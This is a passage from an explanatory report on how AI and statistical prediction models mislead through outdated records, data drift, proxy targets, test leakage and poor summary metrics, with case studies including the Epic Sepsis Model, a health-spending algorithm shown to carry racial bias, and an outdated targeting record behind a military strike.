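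Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible before the war, but that does not establish who should have asked for it.

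Investigators and officials point to causes besides the old record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staffing cuts had reduced Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. If so, the outdated classification was not the only reason for choosing that building. The mission found that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site.

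The same database holds other old records, so the investigators' findings about this one could help commanders avoid further mistakes. But Centcom gave only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, Cohen's sources said. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of satellite imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Centcom received the investigators' report in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

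### Drift and the Epic model in spring 2020

A model can also become less accurate through drift, even when every record it uses is current. Drift is a change over time in the cases the model is used on, or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. The first wave of COVID-19 changed both within weeks, while American hospitals were using version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts before and during that wave. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that total daily alerts rose by 43% at an alert threshold of 6, although the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The share of patients who set off an alert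 rose from 9% to 21%.

Cancelled operations explain part of that increase. People who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill than other inpatients, so the average inpatient is sicker when those operations are cancelled. But even if none of the missing 35% would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14% (nine out of 65), well below 21%. The absence of healthier patients also can't raise the total number of alerts, so the patients who did come in must have set off more of them, either because they were sicker or because the model was scoring them incorrectly.

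A count of alerts cannot separate these two explanations. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that the researchers attributed the higher share of patients with alerts to the cancelled surgeries and to sicker patients. They treated the 43% rise as a measure of the extra burden on staff. They also raised drift as a possible cause and noted that even accurate alerts can be disruptive. Some of the extra alerts were probably right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

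The pandemic also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes. In an invented example of such a shift, a hospital has 1,000 patients in 2019, 50 of them with bacterial sepsis. Of those 50, 40 have a fever, as do 95 of the other 950. A patient with a fever therefore has about a 30% chance of having bacterial sepsis (40 of 135).

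In 2020 the hospital again has 1,000 patients, 50 with bacterial sepsis and 40 of those with a fever. But 300 of the others now have COVID-19, and 210 of them are feverish, as are 65 of the remaining 650. The chance that a feverish patient has bacterial sepsis has fallen to 13% (40 of 315). A model trained on the 2019 patients still uses 30%, even though every thermometer is accurate and every chart is up to date. An alert for fever would still catch 80% of the sepsis cases, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity would not notice that false alerts had almost tripled, from 95 to 275.

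Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the University of Michigan's hospital also used an alert threshold of 6. The hospital switched off the Epic alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. A daily count of alerts could have raised the same concern without anyone first having to establish which patients had sepsis, though it would not have explained the increase.

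This episode is over, and hospitals can retrain version 2 of the model. But retraining takes time to catch up with a sudden change, because a hospital first needs enough new patients with known outcomes, and it has hardly any in the first weeks of a new disease.

### Outdated documents in language-model searches

Some targeting experts hope that AI will catch outdated records like the one for Minab. An automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag a mismatch for a person to review. The Pentagon introduced an effort of this kind, using AI agents, in June 2026, according to the June report in the Los Angeles Times. The check helps only if the public source is newer than the record or independent of it. AI systems that search documents before answering can also retrieve outdated information and reuse it.

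Many language-model systems use retrieval, in which software splits an organization's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way and gives the model the question along with the passages whose numbers are closest. This measure doesn't take into account whether a passage is still in force. Suppose a hospital cuts the starting dose of a drug from 10 mg to 5 mg and keeps both versions of its guideline. The two passages differ only in the dose, so they are almost equally close to a question about it. If the hospital has kept five older versions with the 10 mg dose and the software retrieves five passages, the current one may not be among them.

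When the model receives both the old and new passages, it has to choose between them or point out the conflict. A date in the text helps it choose, but the date is often on a title page, and splitting the document separates that page from the dose. Dates can also mislead. A file uploaded in 2026 may contain a guideline from 2015, and a newsletter from last month may be newer than the official guideline but carry less authority.

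A hospital can avoid relying on the model's judgment by recording when each guideline took effect and when it was replaced, and by removing replaced guidelines from the search. Someone has to maintain those dates, because if nobody enters a replacement, the old guideline stays in the search as the current one.

The answer key used to test such a system can also go stale. If a new guideline changes the correct answer from 10 mg to 5 mg but the key still lists 10 mg, the test marks a system wrong for using the new guideline and right for using the old one.

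## Outcome labels that stand in for the thing that matters

Outcome labels can be current and correctly recorded but still measure the wrong thing. Developers train a model to predict a target, which is an outcome recorded for each past case. If the records don't include the outcome that matters, such as how ill someone is, developers choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The model may then predict the proxy very well and still fail at its purpose.

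### How a model can pass its test and miss its purpose

Suppose a health plan wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest members. To find them, it ranks all its members by how much a model predicts it will spend on each one next year. Each chronic condition costs the plan $2,000 a year for members who live near a clinic, but only $1,200 for members who live far away, because they see a doctor less often. The model predicts these amounts to the dollar. If the plan offers the nursing to everyone with predicted spending above $7,000, members near a clinic qualify with four conditions, while members far away need six.

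A test on new members would show no errors, because it would compare predicted spending with actual spending. A bigger test would give the same result, since it would use the same target. The problem becomes visible only when someone counts the members' health conditions.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Let N be a person's true need, C the proxy in the same units, and e = C − N the proxy's error. A well-trained model estimates the average of C among people with inputs x, which is

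E[C | x] = E[N | x] + E[e | x]

If the average error is the same for all inputs, the last term is constant, and ranking people by predicted C also ranks them by expected need. In the invented plan, the error depends on where a member lives, so the model learns the error along with the need. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that this also happens in linear regression. If the proxy's error is correlated with the inputs, the prediction errors are too.

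*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes mistakes in recording an outcome from choosing the wrong outcome to record. The invented plan has the second problem. Its bills are all correct, so cleaning the data does not help.

Extra inputs can even make matters worse, as *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) illustrates with rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Suppose that 40% of the people released from prison into each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model that ignores the neighbourhood gives everyone a 15% risk of rearrest and correctly treats the two groups as equally likely to reoffend. A model that includes it rates people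 from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, but its developers would see only a higher test score because it predicts rearrests better.

### Health spending as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines the best-known real case, a commercial algorithm that picks patients for care management programs, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrollment if they scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling others who scored above the 55th percentile.

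The researchers had the algorithm's scores, inputs and target, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. They compared data from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, measuring health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

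The algorithm looked fair when judged on spending, which it was built to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending in the following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Scores that predicted spending accurately could still be a poor measure of health because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

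The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model scored highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
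| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, so a developer who picked any of the three could have reported that it beat the other two. But the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last.

People often quote a larger effect from the same study, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from changing the target. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the enrollment cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

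The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

There were reasons to predict spending. The programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that care management does not reduce costs overall. They say it mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead.

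More recent work casts doubt on illness as a target too. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will gain the most from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) tested that assumption among people on Medicaid, the American insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients chosen by predicted benefit later had meaningfully fewer acute care visits than those chosen by predicted risk. Ranking by benefit tended to pick people with a new diagnosis or a denied insurance claim, while ranking by risk tended to pick people with several long-standing illnesses. The study was not a randomized trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a count of chronic conditions is only a proxy for how much a patient would gain from extra care.

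A 2024 US rule, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health providers to discriminate through such tools. It also requires providers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. This duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault in the spending algorithm was in its target. The algorithm would have been covered because it used age and sex, but a provider checking its inputs would have found nothing that indicated race.

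Enforcement of the rule is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the health department had reorganized and removed several compliance resources before providers had to comply. In June 2026, the department announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

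### One sepsis model and three definitions of sepsis

One company chose spending as its target. For sepsis, official bodies and expert panels have produced several competing targets, because the condition is hard to identify from records. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) says that establishing after the fact who had sepsis is inherently difficult and hard to replicate.

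Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters by scoring the same predictions against three of them. The predictions came from a silent trial of version 2 of the Epic model, which covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, and the hospital group had trained its copy of the model on that definition. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to track sepsis across the population.

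| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average PPV (also called precision) as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. The model is best at predicting SEP-1 when measured by AUROC, but best at predicting Sepsis-3 when measured by AUPRC.

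The two metrics rank the sepsis definitions differently mainly because PPV is higher when a condition is more common, and about two and a half times as many cases meet Sepsis-3 as SEP-1. A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. The Epic model's AUPRC is about 13 times that level for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE, so the definitions rank in the same order as they do by AUROC.

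The three definitions select different patients as well as different numbers of them, and the difference in numbers does not explain why the AUROCs differ. This study's version of SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction, and the model uses many of the same vital signs and laboratory values. That may make SEP-1 easier to predict than the other two definitions, which depend on whether a doctor ordered cultures or antibiotics.

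The median warning time also varied by definition: 4.5 hours before onset under SEP-1, 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under ASE. Each definition had its own alert threshold, chosen to balance sensitivity against specificity.

No definition of sepsis is simply the right one. According to Dutta and colleagues, the experts behind Sepsis-3 wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, not to establish who truly had sepsis. The Sepsis-3 criteria for infection catch more real infections than the ASE criteria, but they also flag more patients who have no infection. Epic could therefore advertise an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic could cite 0.85, and both would be correct about the same model and the same patients. An accuracy figure depends on the model, the definition of the outcome and the group of patients, and it can also depend on whether the analyst counts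 scores from after treatment began.

### When the label comes later than the decision

A sepsis label includes an onset time, which determines whether an alert counts as early. Doctors have to decide when to start antibiotics, and that time may be far from the labeled onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

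A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset and raised an alert three hours ahead would pass as an early-warning system, but the alert would come four hours late by these clinicians' judgment. A hospital that used the alert as a prompt to treat could delay antibiotics.

The seven-hour figure may overstate the gap in practice. All eight cases were real sepsis, and someone reading a case description for a survey has fewer distractions than a doctor on a busy ward and faces no consequences for an unnecessary prescription. Eight cases is also a small sample. But even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is long for a condition in which each hour of delay matters.

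### Labels made by experts

When the records contain no usable outcome, developers may pay experts to supply one. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) draws on 11 months of observing managers at a large health care organization as they tested five AI tools. The vendors had promised impressive results for all five, but several did extremely poorly. The question in the title is how the developers produced the "ground truth", the answers they treated as correct.

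One tool classified a single mammogram as likely cancer or likely benign. In the developers' test it outperformed every radiologist, which made headlines. The managers later found that the answers counted as correct came from a panel of radiologists who had each seen only that one image. The profession's standard is a biopsy result and the patient's later health. Without a biopsy, a radiologist would compare images from several visits, order other scans, examine the patient and consider her family history.

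A test that treats radiologists' majority vote as the correct answer can exaggerate a model's advantage over a single radiologist. In a hypothetical panel, three radiologists are each right about 80% of images and make their errors independently, so their majority vote is right 90% of the time. A model that always reproduces the vote scores 100% on the test. A fourth radiologist, who is also right 80% of the time and errs independently, agrees with the vote on only 74% of images. The model leads this radiologist by 26 percentage points on the test but is only 10 points more accurate.

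That lead disappears if the radiologists make the same errors. When a tumour is invisible on the image, all three call the image benign, and a model that does the same is marked correct. The vote is then no more accurate than one radiologist, but the model still scores 100%, and a radiologist who correctly suspected cancer would be marked wrong.

Expert labels are still useful when the task is to match expert opinion, for example in sorting scans for a second reading. Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors how they made the labels, check the answer in technical reports, and compare the method with how the profession judges its own decisions. They regard a vendor's reluctance to discuss this as a serious warning. In the mammogram case, the managers decided to develop a new tool with better labels.

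### What makes a proxy acceptable

The best defence of proxies is that the true outcome is often unavailable. Courts have data on arrests but not on the offences themselves. Most women who have a mammogram never have a biopsy. Calculators such as QRISK2 predict heart attacks over ten years, so developers who insisted on complete follow-up would have to use patients from a decade ago, when treatment may have been different. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has no single precise measure, whereas insurers record spending accurately and for everyone. Developers usually have to choose between proxies, and a good one that is available now may be more useful than waiting ten years for the true outcome.

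Whether a proxy is good depends on its use. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a proxy can be adequate only for a specified claim. Spending is the obvious thing to predict when an insurer sets a budget, but it is a poor way to find the sickest patients. Spending can be a flawed target even in payment formulas, such as the one that sets what the American government pays private Medicare plans. If a group has received too little care in the past, an accurate forecast of its spending carries the shortfall forward, so Stanford HAI's brief *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposes fairer spending targets.

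When a proxy is used to rank people, its error also has to be unrelated to the inputs and to the groups the decision affects. Nobody can establish this from the proxy alone, but a modest sample with a more direct measure can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the health-spending case and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) calls for a "proxy audit" before launch to check what the target measures and for whom.

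Another option is to use several proxies at once. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) warns that removing racial bias from one measure of health does not guarantee its absence from others, and suggests treating health as an unobserved quantity reflected in several recorded measures. This works less well if the measures share a flaw. Spending, prescriptions and diagnoses all depend on seeing a doctor, so a person who never goes looks healthy on all three. The count of chronic conditions has the same weakness, because it leaves out undiagnosed diabetes. If Black patients more often went undiagnosed, the true gap in health at equal scores was wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood tests on a random sample of members, including those who never visit a doctor, would show how much illness the records miss.

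## Test scores inflated by information that arrives too late

A model with correct inputs and a well-chosen target can still score higher in testing than in use if the test includes information that nobody has when the decision must be made. Researchers call this leakage. It happens when test and training cases overlap, or when inputs record events after the decision. It also happens when inputs reflect what a professional already suspects, since the model then adds nothing useful.

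Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed the published evidence in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) and found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on which fields someone has checked, so they don't give the share of all papers with leakage.

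### Test cases the model has already seen

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing and train the model on the rest. The test is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and they often aren't in research on electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers detecting schizophrenia from EEG have few patients, so they cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a case. If they then divide the segments at random, segments from the same person end up in both the training and the test data. The model can learn to recognize that person's brain activity and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training, which doesn't help with a new patient.

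Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG recordings and found leakage in at least 74 of 119 evaluations. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. They then tested several models with and without leakage on three public datasets. On the smallest, with 14 patients and 14 healthy people, the accuracy of a group of decision trees was 97% when the data was split by segment and 65% when it was split by person. The accuracy of a newer model, previously trained on a large and varied collection of EEG recordings, fell from 98% to 73%.

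Brain-scan studies have the same problem. Yagis and colleagues got 94% accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease when they split a dataset by image slice, but 66% when they split it by patient, according to the review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*. Other neuroimaging studies may avoid it more often. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a 2026 review, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. However, the reviewers had to rely on each study's description of its data split, which may not match what the code did.

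Developers can also leak information by using test scores to make choices. If they test ten versions of a model and report the best score, that score is partly luck. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured such effects on 2,047 datasets by running each analysis once correctly and once with a single deliberate mistake.

| Mistake | Average increase in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the data before splitting them | At most 0.005 |
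| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing among model settings by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |

The gain from picking the best random start disappeared in datasets with 5,000 or more cases, so it affects small studies most.

*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports that over 60% of 40 studies selected inputs or filled in missing values before splitting the data, and calls this a fundamental flaw. Roth, however, counts filling in values early among the mistakes that barely matter. Selecting inputs before the split matters more when there are many inputs and few patients, and it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.018 in such datasets. Racz and Csukly, who had about 400 EEG measurements for each of 28 to 84 people, found that early selection inflated accuracy by about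 9 percentage points.

### Test questions in a language model's training data

Language models train on so much material that their developers may not know whether it includes a particular test. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions and has memorized the answers to 40 of the 100 questions in a test. It gets those 40 right, plus about 36 of the other 60, and scores about 76%.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) looked for this kind of overlap in models that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Many of the training sets and tests draw on the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. The audit compared case identifiers and found that the highest accuracies on two tests consistently came with more than 90% overlap. Developers of several later models presented results on one of these tests as validation on outside data without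 mentioning the overlap.

This doesn't prove that memorization produced the high scores. A model trained on the archive might also do well on new images from it, because they come from the same laboratories. The audit found no overlap for some other models, but it could not have detected any, because their developers had not disclosed the training data or had used web images without identifiers.

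### Inputs written after the event

Hospital staff finalize diagnosis codes for billing only after a patient has left or died. Someone may arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, turn out to have appendicitis, go into septic shock and die of cardiac arrest. The final record lists all of these diagnoses, but only the abdominal pain was known on the first day. A model that predicts the death from the final codes is using information that became available only later.

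To measure how much these codes reveal, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. All three had an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than that of published models that also used vital signs and laboratory results. The most informative codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. One model also used a code for a minor eye injury, perhaps because staff are more likely to record minor problems when a patient is not in danger.

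Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current admission, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same admission, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The researchers suspect that the error is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they could not test this.

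A label that seems to indicate timing can also be misleading. Hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add that mark afterwards. The researchers therefore advise developers to check when the record system stored each piece of data, and to leave out anything stored after the moment of prediction.

Sometimes an input is part of the target's definition. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, describes models that predict a label from the same questionnaire answers used to compute it, so they only have to learn the scoring rule.

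### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the inputs

An input can enter the record on time and still be useless because it appears only after a doctor has recognized the problem. In the invented timeline below, a model treats an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis and raises an alert at a score of 6. The doctor orders a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Time | Event | Score |
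|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a cough and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 10:00 | Her temperature reaches 38.5 °C | 4 |
| 11:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics | 4 |
| 11:15 | The model reads the antibiotic order and raises an alert | 9 |
| 12:00 | Blood results show kidney damage, and she meets the criteria for sepsis | 9 |

Counting every score before noon gives the model credit for a 45-minute warning, even though the doctor acted at 11:00, 15 minutes before the alert. If the test counts only scores up to 11:00, the patient's highest score is 4 and the model has missed her.

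The AUROC changes in the same way. Suppose there is another patient who never gets sepsis and whose highest score is 5. The model ranks this pair correctly if the test runs until noon and incorrectly if it stops at 11:00.

### Version 1 of the Epic model

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Habib (2021) noted in an editorial that Epic and University of Colorado Health reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

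Epic's sepsis model depended on doctors' actions for both its inputs and its target. The inputs included antibiotics. The target came from billing codes, with the start of sepsis set at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, when they recognized it, even though clinicians also miss cases.

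Singh helped test the model at Michigan. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospitalizations there and found an AUROC of 0.63. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. The Michigan team tested the model at a different hospital and used a different definition of sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

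A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of timing directly by keeping the definition of sepsis the same and changing only which scores counted. It used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score before the cut-off.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 |
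|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria, as in the invented timeline. Blood cultures made the biggest difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 for scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the fluid order.

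The AUROC of 0.47 does not necessarily mean the model was worse than guessing. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. Many of those without sepsis therefore had more time to reach a high score.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* that some of the Epic model's data probably encode what clinicians already suspect. But this may account for less than half of the drop in the model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the same change in cut-off. Sepsis is harder to predict earlier in a stay, when the record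 contains less data, and that alone could explain a drop of about 0.09. The other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop is a rough estimate of how much it relied on doctors' orders.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations using the same model in other workflows had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without using more of them, and seeing 44% lower odds of dying of sepsis. The 44% figure matches the one in Cull and colleagues' comparison, which is prone to bias.

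An alert can still speed up treatment after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis, so the Michigan results are compatible with faster antibiotics. For example, an alert may prompt a doctor who is waiting for a lactate result to order antibiotics. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients flagged by Epic's model got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warning. The Hospitalist reported that a researcher named Burgin found no consistent pattern at another emergency department, where many alerts came after doctors had started the antibiotic orders.

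### What changed with version 2

In 2022, Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported these changes from company documents. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* identified the new definition as Sepsis-3, which Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model.

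In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues tested version 2 against the time when clinicians recognized sepsis, defined as the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture. For the cases the model caught, the last column of the table gives the median time between its warning and that recognition.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before clinician recognition | Warning time |
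|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, did not maintain even moderate performance against clinician recognition. That makes version 2's result more convincing, because the test could evidently detect this weakness.

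One reason for caution is that clinicians at all four sites were receiving version 2's alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order a lactate test, the model would appear to have predicted a suspicion that the alert had caused.

The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided this problem because no clinician saw the scores. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they counted only scores from before the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This may be largely because their version of Sepsis-3 dates sepsis from the qualifying culture or antibiotics, so the main analysis had already left out most scores from after those orders. Under SEP-1, which does not depend on those orders, the same cut-offs lowered the AUROC slightly.

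Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

The drop to 0.75 could mean that version 2 still relies partly on doctors' suspicions, but a change in which patients were compared could also explain it. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the analysis. That would happen if the researchers kept only patients who had a lactate test at some point. Such patients are sicker than average and more alike, so they are harder to rank, even for a model that ignores doctors' orders. Comparing scores from before and after the lactate order in the same group of patients would help separate the two explanations.

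## Summary figures that hide failures

A test can use correct data and a sensible target, avoid leakage, and still produce a misleading headline figure. That figure summarizes thousands of cases in one number, and the analyst decides what counts as a case and which cases to leave out.

### Accuracy and PPV when a condition is rare

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is the most familiar summary figure, but it is a poor one for rare conditions. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%). At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 650 of those cases, a sensitivity of 62%, and had a specificity of 87.6%, so its accuracy was about 87%. A system that never raised an alert would have had a higher accuracy, 96.7%, while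 missing every case of sepsis.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition, makes the model look better than it is for the same reason. It was 98.5%, but 96.7% of all the patients had no sepsis. The risk among unflagged patients was 1.5%, a little under half the overall risk of 3.3%.

PPV is more informative, and it follows from three numbers. Let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Out of N patients, Np have it and the system flags s × Np of them. The other N(1 − p) don't have it, and the system wrongly flags (1 − c) × N(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels N:

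PPV = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

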